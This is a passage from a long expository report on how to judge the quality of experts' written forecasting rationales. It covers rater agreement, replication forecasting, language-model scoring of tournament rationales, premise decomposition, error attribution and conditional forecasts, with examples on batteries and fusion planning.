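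But nine of the 25 ACH users gave a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, while all 16 control analysts were consistent. An audit of those nine matrices would have graded reasoning that had not produced the answer. A structured record is therefore useful for audit only if someone first checks that the conclusion follows from it.

The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece, warns that standards may also become a performance for the bureaucracy. It points out that AI tools can now test competing hypotheses on a scale that used to take too much work. Software would make the techniques less work to apply, but it would not correct a faulty method of tallying evidence. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) calls for agencies to align structured techniques more closely with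 forecasting methods. If analysts attached a probability to each structured argument, their agencies could eventually find out which techniques work.

### How well raters agree

A quality rating is of little use if it depends mostly on who gives it. Researchers studied this using reports from SWARM, an online platform that the University of Melbourne built under the CREATE programme with funding from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. SWARM users write reports on problems, comment on one another's work and rate it from 0 to 100, and the top-rated report becomes the draft of the group's answer. The problems were invented and came with all the information needed to solve them.

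For *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci and colleagues had postgraduates in London rate SWARM reports on a simplified version of ODNI's scale. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the reports instead of the raters, and is 1 if the raters agree perfectly. For the average of three untrained raters, it was 0.29. It was 0.61 for another group of students, who first spent 45 minutes rating a practice report in twos and threes. The correlation between the students' scores and those of the experienced SWARM team was also higher with practice, at 0.61 compared with 0.29 without it.

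The benefit of training is less certain than these figures suggest. The agreement of 0.61 is based on only ten reports, and its margin of error extends from below zero to 0.89. The three students who rated each report had also practised together, so they may have settled on an interpretation of the scale that another trio would not have shared.

*Better Together* describes a larger test, in which 15 raters each scored the same 64 reports over four days after two hours of joint training. Agreement was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Averaging helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If a single rater's reliability is r, the expected reliability of an average of k raters is

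kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.37, this gives 0.64 for three raters, slightly more than the researchers measured, and 0.90 for fifteen. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters.

A better scale can reduce the number of raters needed. When the researchers dropped the criterion on visuals, agreement among three raters rose to 0.76, almost as high as six raters achieved on the full scale. For a scale that rates technology forecasts, removing a vague criterion might improve agreement more than adding three raters.

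Raters can agree and still miss what makes reasoning good. Some of the 15 complained of "box-ticking", saying that a report earned credit for headings and neatly separated information and could score highly without answering the question. One objected that a report could lose marks for explaining a probability badly but still rate as fair if it offered no explanation. An expert scored this way has a motive to leave out her weakest reasons, which are the ones a later reader most needs to check.

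### Do better reasons go with better forecasts?

In 2011, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers wrote that the agencies had placed a "massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow the standards are more accurate. The studies of rater agreement did not test that claim. The SWARM problems had known solutions, but they were puzzles rather than forecasts.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, scored 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on a prediction market open to people across the intelligence community. Because the reports expressed their forecasts in words, experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was substantially more accurate than the reports.

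David Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell* (2019) that readers should not yet trust this result. The five analysts who turned the reports' wording into probabilities had stated their own forecasts first, so their reading of a report may partly reflect what they already believed. Words like "likely" leave plenty of room for this. If the event happens, "likely" gets a Brier score of 0.20 when read as 55% and 0.04 when read as 80%. Mandel had himself urged agencies to look at methods of this kind, so he was not defending the traditional reports. The study also compares the reports as a group with the market, so it cannot show whether the better-argued reports were more accurate.

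Research on replication comes closer to the question because it provides both written reasons and outcomes. In the repliCATS project, participants predicted whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. They used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a relative of Delphi in which participants hold a discussion between two private estimates. Before the discussion, each participant read the paper and gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability that the finding would replicate. They also gave their reasons, which the whole group then saw.

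In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), five groups of five people assessed 25 claims this way. They classified 84% of the claims correctly. Participants whose reasoning was broader made more accurate forecasts, and the more accurate participants were more likely to mention factors such as the size of the reported effect or the reputation of the research field.

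But 25 claims is a small sample. There was also some evidence that people who knew more statistics were more accurate, so broad reasoning may be a sign of knowledge instead of a cause of accuracy. In that case, telling everyone to write down more kinds of reasons might not improve their accuracy.

*Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, by Fraser, Bush and colleagues, reports the same 84%, apparently from the same exercise, and an "area under the curve" of 0.94. This means that when a claim that replicated is compared with one that did not, the method gave the first a higher probability 94% of the time.

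Participants did much worse on newer research. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) covers 100 claims about the pandemic from papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Researchers completed 29 replications with enough data to be informative, and 19 of them succeeded. Participants experienced in evaluating research classified 61% of these claims correctly, and beginners 69%. Predicting success every time would have been correct for 66% of them.

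Both groups came close to the overall success rate, predicting 65% and 69%, but they could barely tell which claims would succeed. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.25 for the experienced participants and 0.18 for the beginners. With only 29 replications, either correlation could be due to chance. Forecasts about new technologies probably have more in common with these claims than with findings from established fields, since experts on a new technology also have little past research to go on.

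Neither result settles whether rating the reasons would have identified the better forecasts. But the project has released a dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, that allows a much larger test. It contains participants' estimates and free-text reasoning for 4,000 published claims and for a pilot study of 25. For any claim with a replication, researchers can rate the reasons, by hand or with software, and compare the ratings with the replication's result.

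## What the written reasons of accurate forecasters have in common

Many forecasters in tournaments wrote down their reasons, and the outcomes are now known, so researchers can already compare those reasons with accuracy, as the repliCATS data let them do for scientific findings. If accurate forecasters share certain habits of reasoning, a rater could look for those habits in a new rationale.

Early researchers mostly counted words. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) collected 55,099 forecasts with written reasons from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, and compared the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate. The accurate forecasters wrote about 50% more. They used more numbers and less emotional language, quoted outside sources more often, and expressed uncertainty more often. They also wrote more about the past, while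 the inaccurate forecasters used words like "now" and "soon" more often.

A program trained on the texts could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zong and colleagues then tested it on people whose writing it had not been trained on, using only each person's first rationale. Of the 100 people their best model ranked highest, 67 belonged to the more accurate half. Ranking people by the Brier score of their first forecast instead put 62 from that half in the top 100, but that score can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

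Hedging is harder to interpret. Zong and colleagues also studied a separate set of notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted company earnings, comparing each analyst's accurate forecasts with the same analyst's inaccurate ones. This time the accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. The two results come from different subjects and different comparisons, but both could easily be true. People who admit doubt may be better forecasters overall and still do best on the questions where they have least doubt. A "perhaps" in the battery engineer's rationale would then be a reason to trust her forecasts more in general, but to trust that particular one less than her others.

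### Comparison classes and "however"

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked for particular habits of reasoning as well as word types. Their preprint, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, illustrates them with a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

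The remark about Kim's feelings is an example of the inside view, because it uses only the details of the case. The remark about 2017 is an example of the outside view, because it starts from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. A forecaster can use a comparison class to calculate a base rate. If North Korea had launched such missiles in three of the previous twenty quarters, the base rate would be 15% per quarter, and the forecaster could adjust it for anything unusual about the summer of 2019.

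The other habit is dialectical complexity, which means weighing considerations that support different conclusions, typically with words like "however". Elaborative complexity means giving several reasons for the same conclusion, with words like "moreover". Because forecasters in these tournaments are more often overconfident than underconfident, the researchers expected accuracy to be associated with dialectical complexity but not with elaborative complexity.

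Two longer answers to the missile question show the difference. One forecaster wrote that North Korea had tested short-range missiles in May, was not afraid to do so, and would probably test again. Another wrote that missile tests in 2017 had brought President Trump to the negotiating table, so North Korea might repeat the tactic now that he was distracted. But too much attention could get North Korea into trouble with China, the forecaster added, so a launch was possible but not very likely. The researchers' software scored the first answer 1.5 and the second 4 on a seven-point scale of overall complexity.

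Among 485 online workers in the 2019 tournament, the correlation with accuracy was 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity. The correlations were higher, at 0.32 and 0.28, in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. A correlation of 0.32 is useful but modest, since it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

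The software was crude. It recognised comparison classes from words such as "last", "average" and "between", and its scores on 332 new rationales correlated at 0.52 with one researcher's grading. Errors like these usually make a real relationship with accuracy look weaker. Length could make it look stronger, because a longer text has more room for past cases and objections. But comparison classes and dialectical complexity predicted accuracy significantly better than word count in both tournaments, while elaborative complexity did not.

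In *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) found a similar sign using a different method. They showed forecasters' comments to other forecasters and measured whether the readers' forecasts improved, much as Karger and colleagues later proposed to score rationales. The comments that helped tended to have more complex sentences, joined by words such as "though" and "whereas".

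#### The CHAMPS KNOW checklist

Comparison classes are also the first item in CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist for training forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won ACE. The name stands for ten pieces of advice:

- Comparison classes: find similar past cases and work out the base rate.
- Hunt for information, and share it.
- Adjust the forecast as evidence comes in, and explain why.
- Models: use mathematical or statistical ones where they help.
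- Post-mortems: learn from past failures and successes.
- Select the questions that deserve the effort.
- Know the power-players and what they want.
- Norms: find out which laws and institutional rules matter.
- Other perspectives: look for blind spots.
- Wildcards: allow for rare events that would upset the forecast.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training in the checklist took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, which would lower an average score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. Most of the advice would also suit the battery engineer, though her power-players are carmakers and cell manufacturers, and the rules that matter to her are safety regulations.

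People are poor at reporting whether they follow such advice. In the last year of ACE, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Their ticks correlated only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's scores of the same forecasters' rationales.

### Turning sixty habits into one score

By 2026, researchers could use language models to look for much subtler habits. Karvetski and colleagues, a largely different team from the one in 2022, developed 60 "Explanation Quality Markers", which are patterns of reasoning, each with a name and a short description. Most also come with a prediction of whether the pattern goes with good or bad forecasts. "Statistical Reasoning", for instance, means using past data or a base rate, and should go with accuracy. "Simplification Bias" means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic one, and should go with inaccuracy.

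The researchers took their rationales from the Good Judgment Project. About 175,000 of the 424,764 rationales in its archive consist of one of ten short phrases that explain nothing, such as "Affirming prior forecast". The researchers kept only the first rationale that each person wrote on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales, half of them no longer than 35 words.

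OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each rationale on every pattern, with 0 for no evidence, 1 for some evidence and 2 for clear evidence. It was also given the question, the rules for settling it and the forecaster's probability. Scoring the whole collection cost about $400. The researchers discarded ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, which left 50 scores for each rationale.

To turn these into a single score, they needed a weight for each pattern. An ordinary regression would choose the weights that best fit the data, but with so many patterns it would also fit accidents, such as a turn of phrase that happened to occur in a few lucky forecasts. LASSO regression guards against this by charging for every weight it uses. It chooses the weights b to minimise

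average of (accuracy − b₀ − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂ − …)² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …),

where the x's are the pattern scores, rescaled to have the same spread. The larger λ is, the more a weight has to improve the fit to be worth its cost, and weights that don't improve it enough become exactly zero. The researchers chose λ by testing different values on data they had kept out of the fitting.

They also divided the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four and scored the rationales in the fifth, repeating this until they had scored every group. This meant that no rationale was scored with weights fitted to the outcome of its own question. To score forecasters, they averaged each person's patterns over a season and divided up the people instead of the questions.

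About 20 patterns kept a weight in each version. Some of the more revealing ones are below.

| Pattern | What the model looks for | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The probability fits the text's conclusion and its degree of doubt | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Timing | The text takes account of the time left | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | The text calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | 0.011 | 0.014 |
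| Statistical Reasoning | The text uses past data or a base rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Inside View | The text ignores past cases | 0 | −0.027 |
| Simplification Bias | The text oversimplifies | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Extreme Confidence | The text says the event "will" or "will not" happen, or is nearly certain | −0.019 | 0 |

For single forecasts, the formula predicts how much better a forecast's Brier score will be than the recent crowd's. The starting value b₀ is −0.045 because the average forecast did slightly worse than the crowd. For a rationale that is one standard deviation above average on "Forecast and Rationale Align" and average on everything else, the formula predicts −0.045 + 0.023 = −0.022.

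The weights are not reliable advice for forecasters. "Statistical Reasoning" has almost no weight, although base rates come first in the training. When two patterns carry much the same information, LASSO tends to give the weight to one of them, and in the forecaster version "Inside View" already penalises people who ignore past cases. "Extreme Confidence" and "Inevitable or Impossible" sound alike but have opposite signs in the version for single forecasts. The model may have been separating bluster from confidence justified by the facts, but the weights alone are not enough to establish that.

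### How well the score predicts accuracy

The score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues applied the same procedure to the older text methods, including word categories and the 2022 software for comparison classes, and got correlations of 0.06 and 0.39. Of the 36 individual patterns with a clear relationship to forecasters' accuracy, 34 went in the predicted direction. One exception was "Wallowing in Uncertainty", or lamenting that a situation is too complex to forecast, which was associated with slightly better accuracy.

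Replacing GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the correlations only a little, to 0.15 and 0.54. The two models agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present. Changing the procedure mattered more. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time, it found clear evidence in 497 of 500 rationales that the text contradicted the forecast. It had not done so when it scored all 60 patterns together. Pattern scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same procedure.

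#### Luck in single forecasts

The gap between 0.19 and 0.51 is partly due to luck. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 20% chance and a forecaster gives it 10%, which is the true probability. If the event does not happen, she beats the crowd by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If it does, she loses by 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. On average she is ahead by 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.01, but the standard deviation of her result is 0.06, six times her average advantage.

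Now suppose that forecasters' real advantages over the crowd have a standard deviation of 0.01, that luck adds 0.06 to each result, and that a rationale score measures the real advantage perfectly. Its correlation with single results would still be only

0.01 / √(0.01² + 0.06²) = 0.16.

Over 50 questions, the variation due to luck falls to 0.06/√50 = 0.0085, and the same perfect score would correlate at 0.76 with average results. These figures are invented, and 0.19 is not the highest correlation possible in the real data, because a more flexible model reached 0.22 with the same patterns. But the example shows why a low correlation for single forecasts is weak evidence against a rating method.

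#### Other ways to spot a good forecaster

It is fairer to compare the written reasons with other information someone could have about a forecaster. Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights on one season of the tournament and applied them to the next, alongside several simpler indicators. The table shows average correlations with accuracy in the later season.

| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
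|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Rationale score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text methods | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy is clearly the best indicator of how accurate a forecaster will be. For an expert who has no track record and forecasts only once, leaving no updates to measure, the rationale score is the best remaining indicator in the table.

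But the 0.55 comes from averaging each person's score over at least five rationales, and usually more. With only one rationale per expert, the figure would probably be closer to 0.16. The organiser of a technology survey could get closer to 0.55 by asking each expert for reasons on ten or twenty questions. Most of those questions could take decades to resolve, because once the weights are fixed, the score can be calculated without knowing the outcomes.

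#### Good at finding the worst

The score is more useful for finding poor forecasts than excellent ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group's Brier scores were on average 0.13 worse than the crowd's. By the third group the gap had shrunk to 0.04, and accuracy barely improved over the remaining six. When forecasters were compared instead of individual forecasts, accuracy kept improving further up the scale, but most of the gain was again at the bottom.

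This limits how much the score can improve a panel's combined answer. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty with the best rationales. That hardly improved the median, because most bad forecasts already have little effect on it. If five people answer 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 95%, dropping the 95% moves the mean from 36% to about 21%, but the median only from 25% to 22.5%.

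Selecting forecasters worked better than selecting individual forecasts. The combined forecasts improved when the researchers kept only the forecasters whose rationales had scored well on average over the season, or only those with the best past accuracy. A low score on one rationale is still a useful warning for someone who has to rely on a single adviser.

### What human readers reward

In the final season of ACE, forecasters who had already answered a question read other forecasters' rationales for it. They rated the usefulness of each rationale from 1 to 5, according to how well it applied CHAMPS KNOW. Karvetski and colleagues compared the average ratings of 5,190 rationales with the results.

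The ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the machine's score on the same rationales. For the accuracy of forecasters, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50, but this difference could be due to chance because only 141 people had enough rated rationales.

Readers misjudged forecasts largely because they gave length far too much weight. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), though length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. They also hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign in the researchers' analysis. They were right, on average, to like facts and concrete detail and to dislike vague generalities and gut feeling.

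The raters were collectively quite consistent, so disagreement between them cannot account for the weak result. Any two raters' scores correlated at only 0.33 on average, similar to the agreement between single raters of SWARM reports. But each rationale had about eleven ratings, and by the formula for averaging raters, their average should have a reliability of 11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33) = 0.84. The raters were rewarding things that had little to do with accuracy, and adding more raters would not fix that.

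The comparison was not quite fair to the human raters, however, because GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability and they did not. Without it, they could not judge whether the rationale fit the forecast, and "Forecast and Rationale Align" has the largest weight in the machine's score. Showing them the probability might have narrowed the gap.

#### A test on new questions

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, long after the events in ACE, so it may also have marked down some forecasts because the data included the outcomes. To rule this out, the researchers applied the weights from ACE, unchanged, to an experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. For each question, participants gave three dates or amounts, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the answer would be no later or larger, as an expert might when asked when a technology will arrive. The researchers scored these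 with pinball loss and ranked the forecasts on each question.

| | ACE, final season | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts: machine's score | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Single forecasts: human ratings | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Forecasters: machine's score | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Forecasters: human ratings | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The machine's score still worked well with new people, new questions and a new kind of forecast, so memory cannot have been the main reason for its success. But human ratings were now slightly better for single forecasts. They also differed between good and very good forecasts, while the machine's score barely changed.

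The 2025 raters judged how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecast, rather than how well it followed a checklist. That may be a better question, but the two studies differed in so many other ways that the wording may not explain the difference in their results. Length still influenced the ratings heavily, with a correlation of 0.53. Human and machine scores for single rationales had a correlation of only 0.26, so combining the two might work better than using either alone.

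### Would better rationales make better forecasts?

All these results are correlations, so a good rationale may be a sign of skill rather than a cause of accuracy, as with the broad reasoning in the repliCATS project. ACE provides a partial test because its organisers randomly chose who received training in probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received the training with 199 who did not.

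The training led people to write longer rationales (43 words on average instead of 29). Even after allowing for length, their rationales scored higher on "Statistical Reasoning", "Fact Based" and three other patterns that the training encouraged. But their forecasts were no more accurate. Across three seasons, the trained and untrained groups both finished about an eighth of a standard deviation below average.

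This result is compatible with the gains of 6 to 11% that Chang and colleagues found, since a comparison of about 400 people could easily miss an improvement of that size. But it shows that rationales can improve on paper without a visible gain in accuracy, so it is risky to tell experts in advance which patterns will earn a high score. An expert could add a base rate to the text after settling on a number. ACE forecasters had no reason to do this to raise a language model's score, because the model did not yet exist.

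### Why dates for new technologies are a harder case

The tournament questions were mainly about politics and economics over the following weeks or months. Karvetski and colleagues class 15 of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament as technology. Their two examples are whether a serious nuclear or radiological accident would happen and whether two telecoms companies would announce a deal, neither of which concerns the arrival of something new.

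Some of the patterns may matter less over longer periods. One ACE forecaster, writing on 20 December 2013, gave a 2% chance that six-nation talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January, partly because little time was left. "Timing" rewards this kind of reasoning. The time remaining is much less informative for a forecast about 2040 that still has 14 years to run. Comparison classes are also harder to choose. North Korean missile launches resemble one another, but solid-state batteries could be compared with earlier battery chemistries, new car components or materials that never left the laboratory, and each class would suggest a different date.

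The patterns that technology forecasts need most are among the ten that were too rare to keep in the analysis. They include breaking a problem into parts and combining the answers, stating how sure one is of each step in an argument, testing how the result changes with the assumptions, and judging whether a source is reliable. The battery engineer does the first two by giving two premises and a probability for each. Forecasters who write 35 words about next month's news seldom reason this way, so the tournaments cannot show whether such reasoning is associated with accuracy.

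A more basic limit is that the patterns measure the form of an argument. Verifiable details count toward "Fact Based", but GPT-4o saw only the text and the question and did not verify them. If the engineer writes that a pilot factory scrapped 12% of its cells last quarter, she gets the same credit whether the true figure is 12% or 33%.

The same problem arises when AI systems write the reasons. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models forecast football matches, another model labelled 1,456 of their rationales by topic, such as injuries, recent form or betting odds. The labels show that a rationale mentions an injury, but not whether the player was injured or whether the injury affected the forecast. Checking a stated fact requires an outside source, such as the factory for the engineer's 12%.

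## Turning an argument about timing into claims that can be checked

Most rationales contain few statements as definite as "the factory scrapped 12% of its cells last quarter", which can be checked against the factory's records. An expert is more likely to write that waste will come down and prices will follow, which nobody can check because it has no figure or date. Someone has to turn it into claims that could turn out to be false, ideally the expert herself, and before anyone knows the outcome.

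### From prose to premises

To find the premises, the expert can suppose that each sentence of her rationale is false, one at a time, and ask whether her forecast would change. If the battery engineer mentions that solid-state cells charge faster than ordinary ones, but would keep her 70% even without that advantage, the remark is not a premise.

Each premise then needs an observable measure and a deadline. Tetlock and colleagues hold forecasting questions to a "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer without asking what the question means. They acknowledge that their own questions may have fallen short, for example on what makes a country a formally declared nuclear power. The engineer's premise that some factory will scrap fewer than one in twenty cells would also fail the test because it doesn't specify how large the factory has to be.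 A laboratory that makes 40 cells and scraps one would meet it.

Finally, she gives each premise a probability and says what she would forecast if it failed.

| Premise | Measure | Deadline | Probability | Forecast if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories learn to make the cells with little waste | A factory making a million cells a year scraps under 5% of them for a full quarter | End of 2029 | 80% | 15% by 2032, even odds by 2036 |
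| The cells become nearly as cheap as ordinary ones | Average contract price at most 20% above lithium-ion | End of 2030 | 80% | 15% by 2032, even odds by 2037 |

Experts usually leave out the last column, but without it a reader who learns in January 2030 that factories still scrap a tenth of their cells cannot tell how much that matters to the forecast. The column also determines the engineer's forecast if the scrap premise comes true. Her forecasts for the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, must average 70%, so 0.8x + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.70, where x is her forecast if the premise comes true, and x is about 84%. A premise whose failure would only lower her forecast from 70% to 67% is hardly worth checking.

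### Dividing a missed date among its causes

Arguments about timing often combine a rate of progress with a level that has to be reached. Take an invented product that costs 100 today. An expert expects the cost to fall by 15% a year and thinks the product will be viable at 20. Her date is therefore

ln(20/100) / ln(0.85) = 9.9 years away.

The product arrived after 8.0 years, fairly close to the forecast of ten. But the forecast had the wrong values for both the annual fall in cost, which was 25%, and the viable level, which was 10. Error attribution measures how each mistake affected the date by substituting one true value at a time.

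| Yearly fall in cost | Viable cost | Years until viable |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (expected) | 20 (expected) | 9.9 |
| 25% (true) | 20 (expected) | 5.6 |
| 15% (expected) | 10 (true) | 14.2 |
| 25% (true) | 10 (true) | 8.0 |

Correcting the rate first moves the date from 9.9 years to 5.6, a change of −4.3. Correcting it after the threshold moves the date from 14.2 years to 8.0, a change of −6.2. The order matters because a faster rate saves more time when the cost has further to fall. Neither order is more natural, so the fair solution is to average the changes from both orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The rate error then accounts for −5.2 years and the threshold error for +3.3, which add up to the −1.9 years between the forecast and the truth. With three premises, there would be six orders to average.

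The date was nearly right because two large errors offset each other, which may not happen next time. Suppose the expert forecasts a similar product that everyone knows will sell at 50. She will say 4.3 years, but at the true rate it will take 2.4.

Probabilities can also hide offsetting errors. Tetlock and colleagues describe forecasters who start too high but barely raise their estimates for longer periods, for example giving an event a 50% chance within 5 years and 60% within both 10 and 25. If the true risk is 17% in every five-year period, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.83⁵ = 61%. The forecaster's 25-year estimate is then almost exactly right, although the 5-year estimate was about three times the true risk. Someone who believed the risk was 50% in every five-year period should have given 97% for 25 years.

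### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Some dates rest on a decision that the expert has no special ability to predict, such as whether a government will pay for a programme. She can then give separate forecasts for the two cases. If T is the technology arriving by a certain date and C is the condition,

P(T) = P(C) P(T|C) + P(not C) P(T|not C),

where P(T|C) is the probability of T if C happens. An expert who sees a 30% chance of funding, an 80% chance of success with it and a 10% chance without it should give 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 overall.

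Suppose the government does not pay and the technology does not arrive. The Brier score is 0.09 for the 30% forecast that the government would pay, 0.01 for the 10% forecast that the technology would arrive without the money, and 0.10 for the overall 31% forecast that it would arrive. The 80% forecast that it would arrive with the money cannot be scored, because nobody saw what would have happened if the government had paid. Unfortunately, that forecast matters most to anyone deciding whether to fund the next programme.

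The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five paths to a demonstration reactor that would show fusion could supply commercial electricity. Because the planners did not control the budget, each path, which they called a "Logic", had its own level of funding and date. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 to the reactor's first operation.

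| Logic | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | None given |
| II | Moderate expansion | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | Late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners also said how the date would depend on results. Under Logic III, they meant to review the tokamak, the leading reactor design, in 1979 and grade its physics and engineering as good, fair or poor. Their reference case put a reactor in 1998, an optimistic case in 1995 and a pessimistic case in 2005. Poor results would have meant waiting for another review in 1982. Stating these conditions serves the same purpose as the last column of the engineer's table.

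No demonstration reactor opened in 1998, but Congress had not provided the money either. Logic III called for $755 million in 1982, almost twice the $403 million of Logic II. Actual budgets fell far short of that path and were still under pressure two decades later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, the 1996 appropriation was 40% below the Department of Energy's request, and Congress told the department to shift the programme towards basic fusion science. The 1998 date therefore can't be scored as a hit or a miss. The planners' warning that Logic I might never produce a practical system looks better, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it. Because the plan gave no probabilities, nobody can compute a Brier score for any of it.

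Some smaller claims can be checked. The planners expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, a large experiment that was already funded, to start in mid-1981, but it first ran in December 1982. From a list of such milestones, readers could have learned something about the planners' judgment long before 1998.

The plan also shows why a conditional forecast is easy to misread. Logic III expanded the work on the assumption that progress was adequate, and a government is more likely to keep paying when experiments go well. Funding is therefore partly a sign that fusion turned out to be easy. An expert could rightly give a high probability of success "if Congress funds it" even if the money itself made little difference. The expert should say whether the forecast assumes funding that depends on good results or funding that comes regardless.

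### Does breaking a question into parts improve the estimate?

Listing premises makes an argument checkable but could still make the forecast worse. The main evidence concerns multiplicative decomposition, in which people estimate several quantities and multiply them instead of guessing the answer directly. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected this to help only when the answer was an extreme number and people were very uncertain about it. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind, but not on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems, and decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain values.

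A little arithmetic suggests why. Suppose people multiply three estimates, each typically off by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 10, but worse than one that is off by a factor of 2. If all three errors go in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 8.

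For technology forecasts, this supports breaking up a question such as how many tonnes of a rare material the world's car batteries will need in 2040. It gives weaker support for breaking up a question about a date, because most experts' guesses at a year do not differ by factors of ten. The better reason to list the premises behind a date is that someone can check them.

A long list of premises is hard to use because each combination of premises needs its own forecast. Three yes-or-no premises have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. An expert who has to make a thousand forecasts will not think hard about any of them. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) treats the number of conditions as a choice that affects how precise the combined forecast will be.

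### Drawing the argument as a network

Premises also tend to depend on one another. If factories go on scrapping a third of their cells, the cells will stay expensive. A Bayesian network can represent this as a diagram with one box for each variable, arrows from causes to effects, and a table of probabilities for each box. In the engineer's network, arrows run from scrap to price and from both of these to sales. She has to supply seven numbers:

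- Scrap falls in time: 80%.
- Price falls in time: 90% if scrap has fallen, 40% if it has not.
- Sales reach the mark by 2032: 90% if both have fallen, 30% if only scrap has, 30% if only price has, and 5% if neither has.

The chance that both premises hold is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, higher than the 0.64 it would be if they were independent. The chance that exactly one holds is 0.16, and the chance that neither holds is 0.12. Her forecast is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.70. If scrap stays high, her forecast drops to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, the figure in her table.

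Few experts would do this by hand. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes software that helps groups with no training in the subject build such networks. The name stands for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi. The CREATE programme funded both this software and the SWARM platform. Users explore the problem, choose variables, draw the arrows, enter probabilities, try out scenarios and write a report. They attempt each step alone before seeing anyone else's work, and a facilitator assembles the group's version.

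One of the training problems concerns Sam, a swimmer who fails a drug test. Only 1% of swimmers cheat, and the test catches 95% of cheats but also flags 2% of honest athletes. After one positive result, the probability that Sam cheated is

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 32%.

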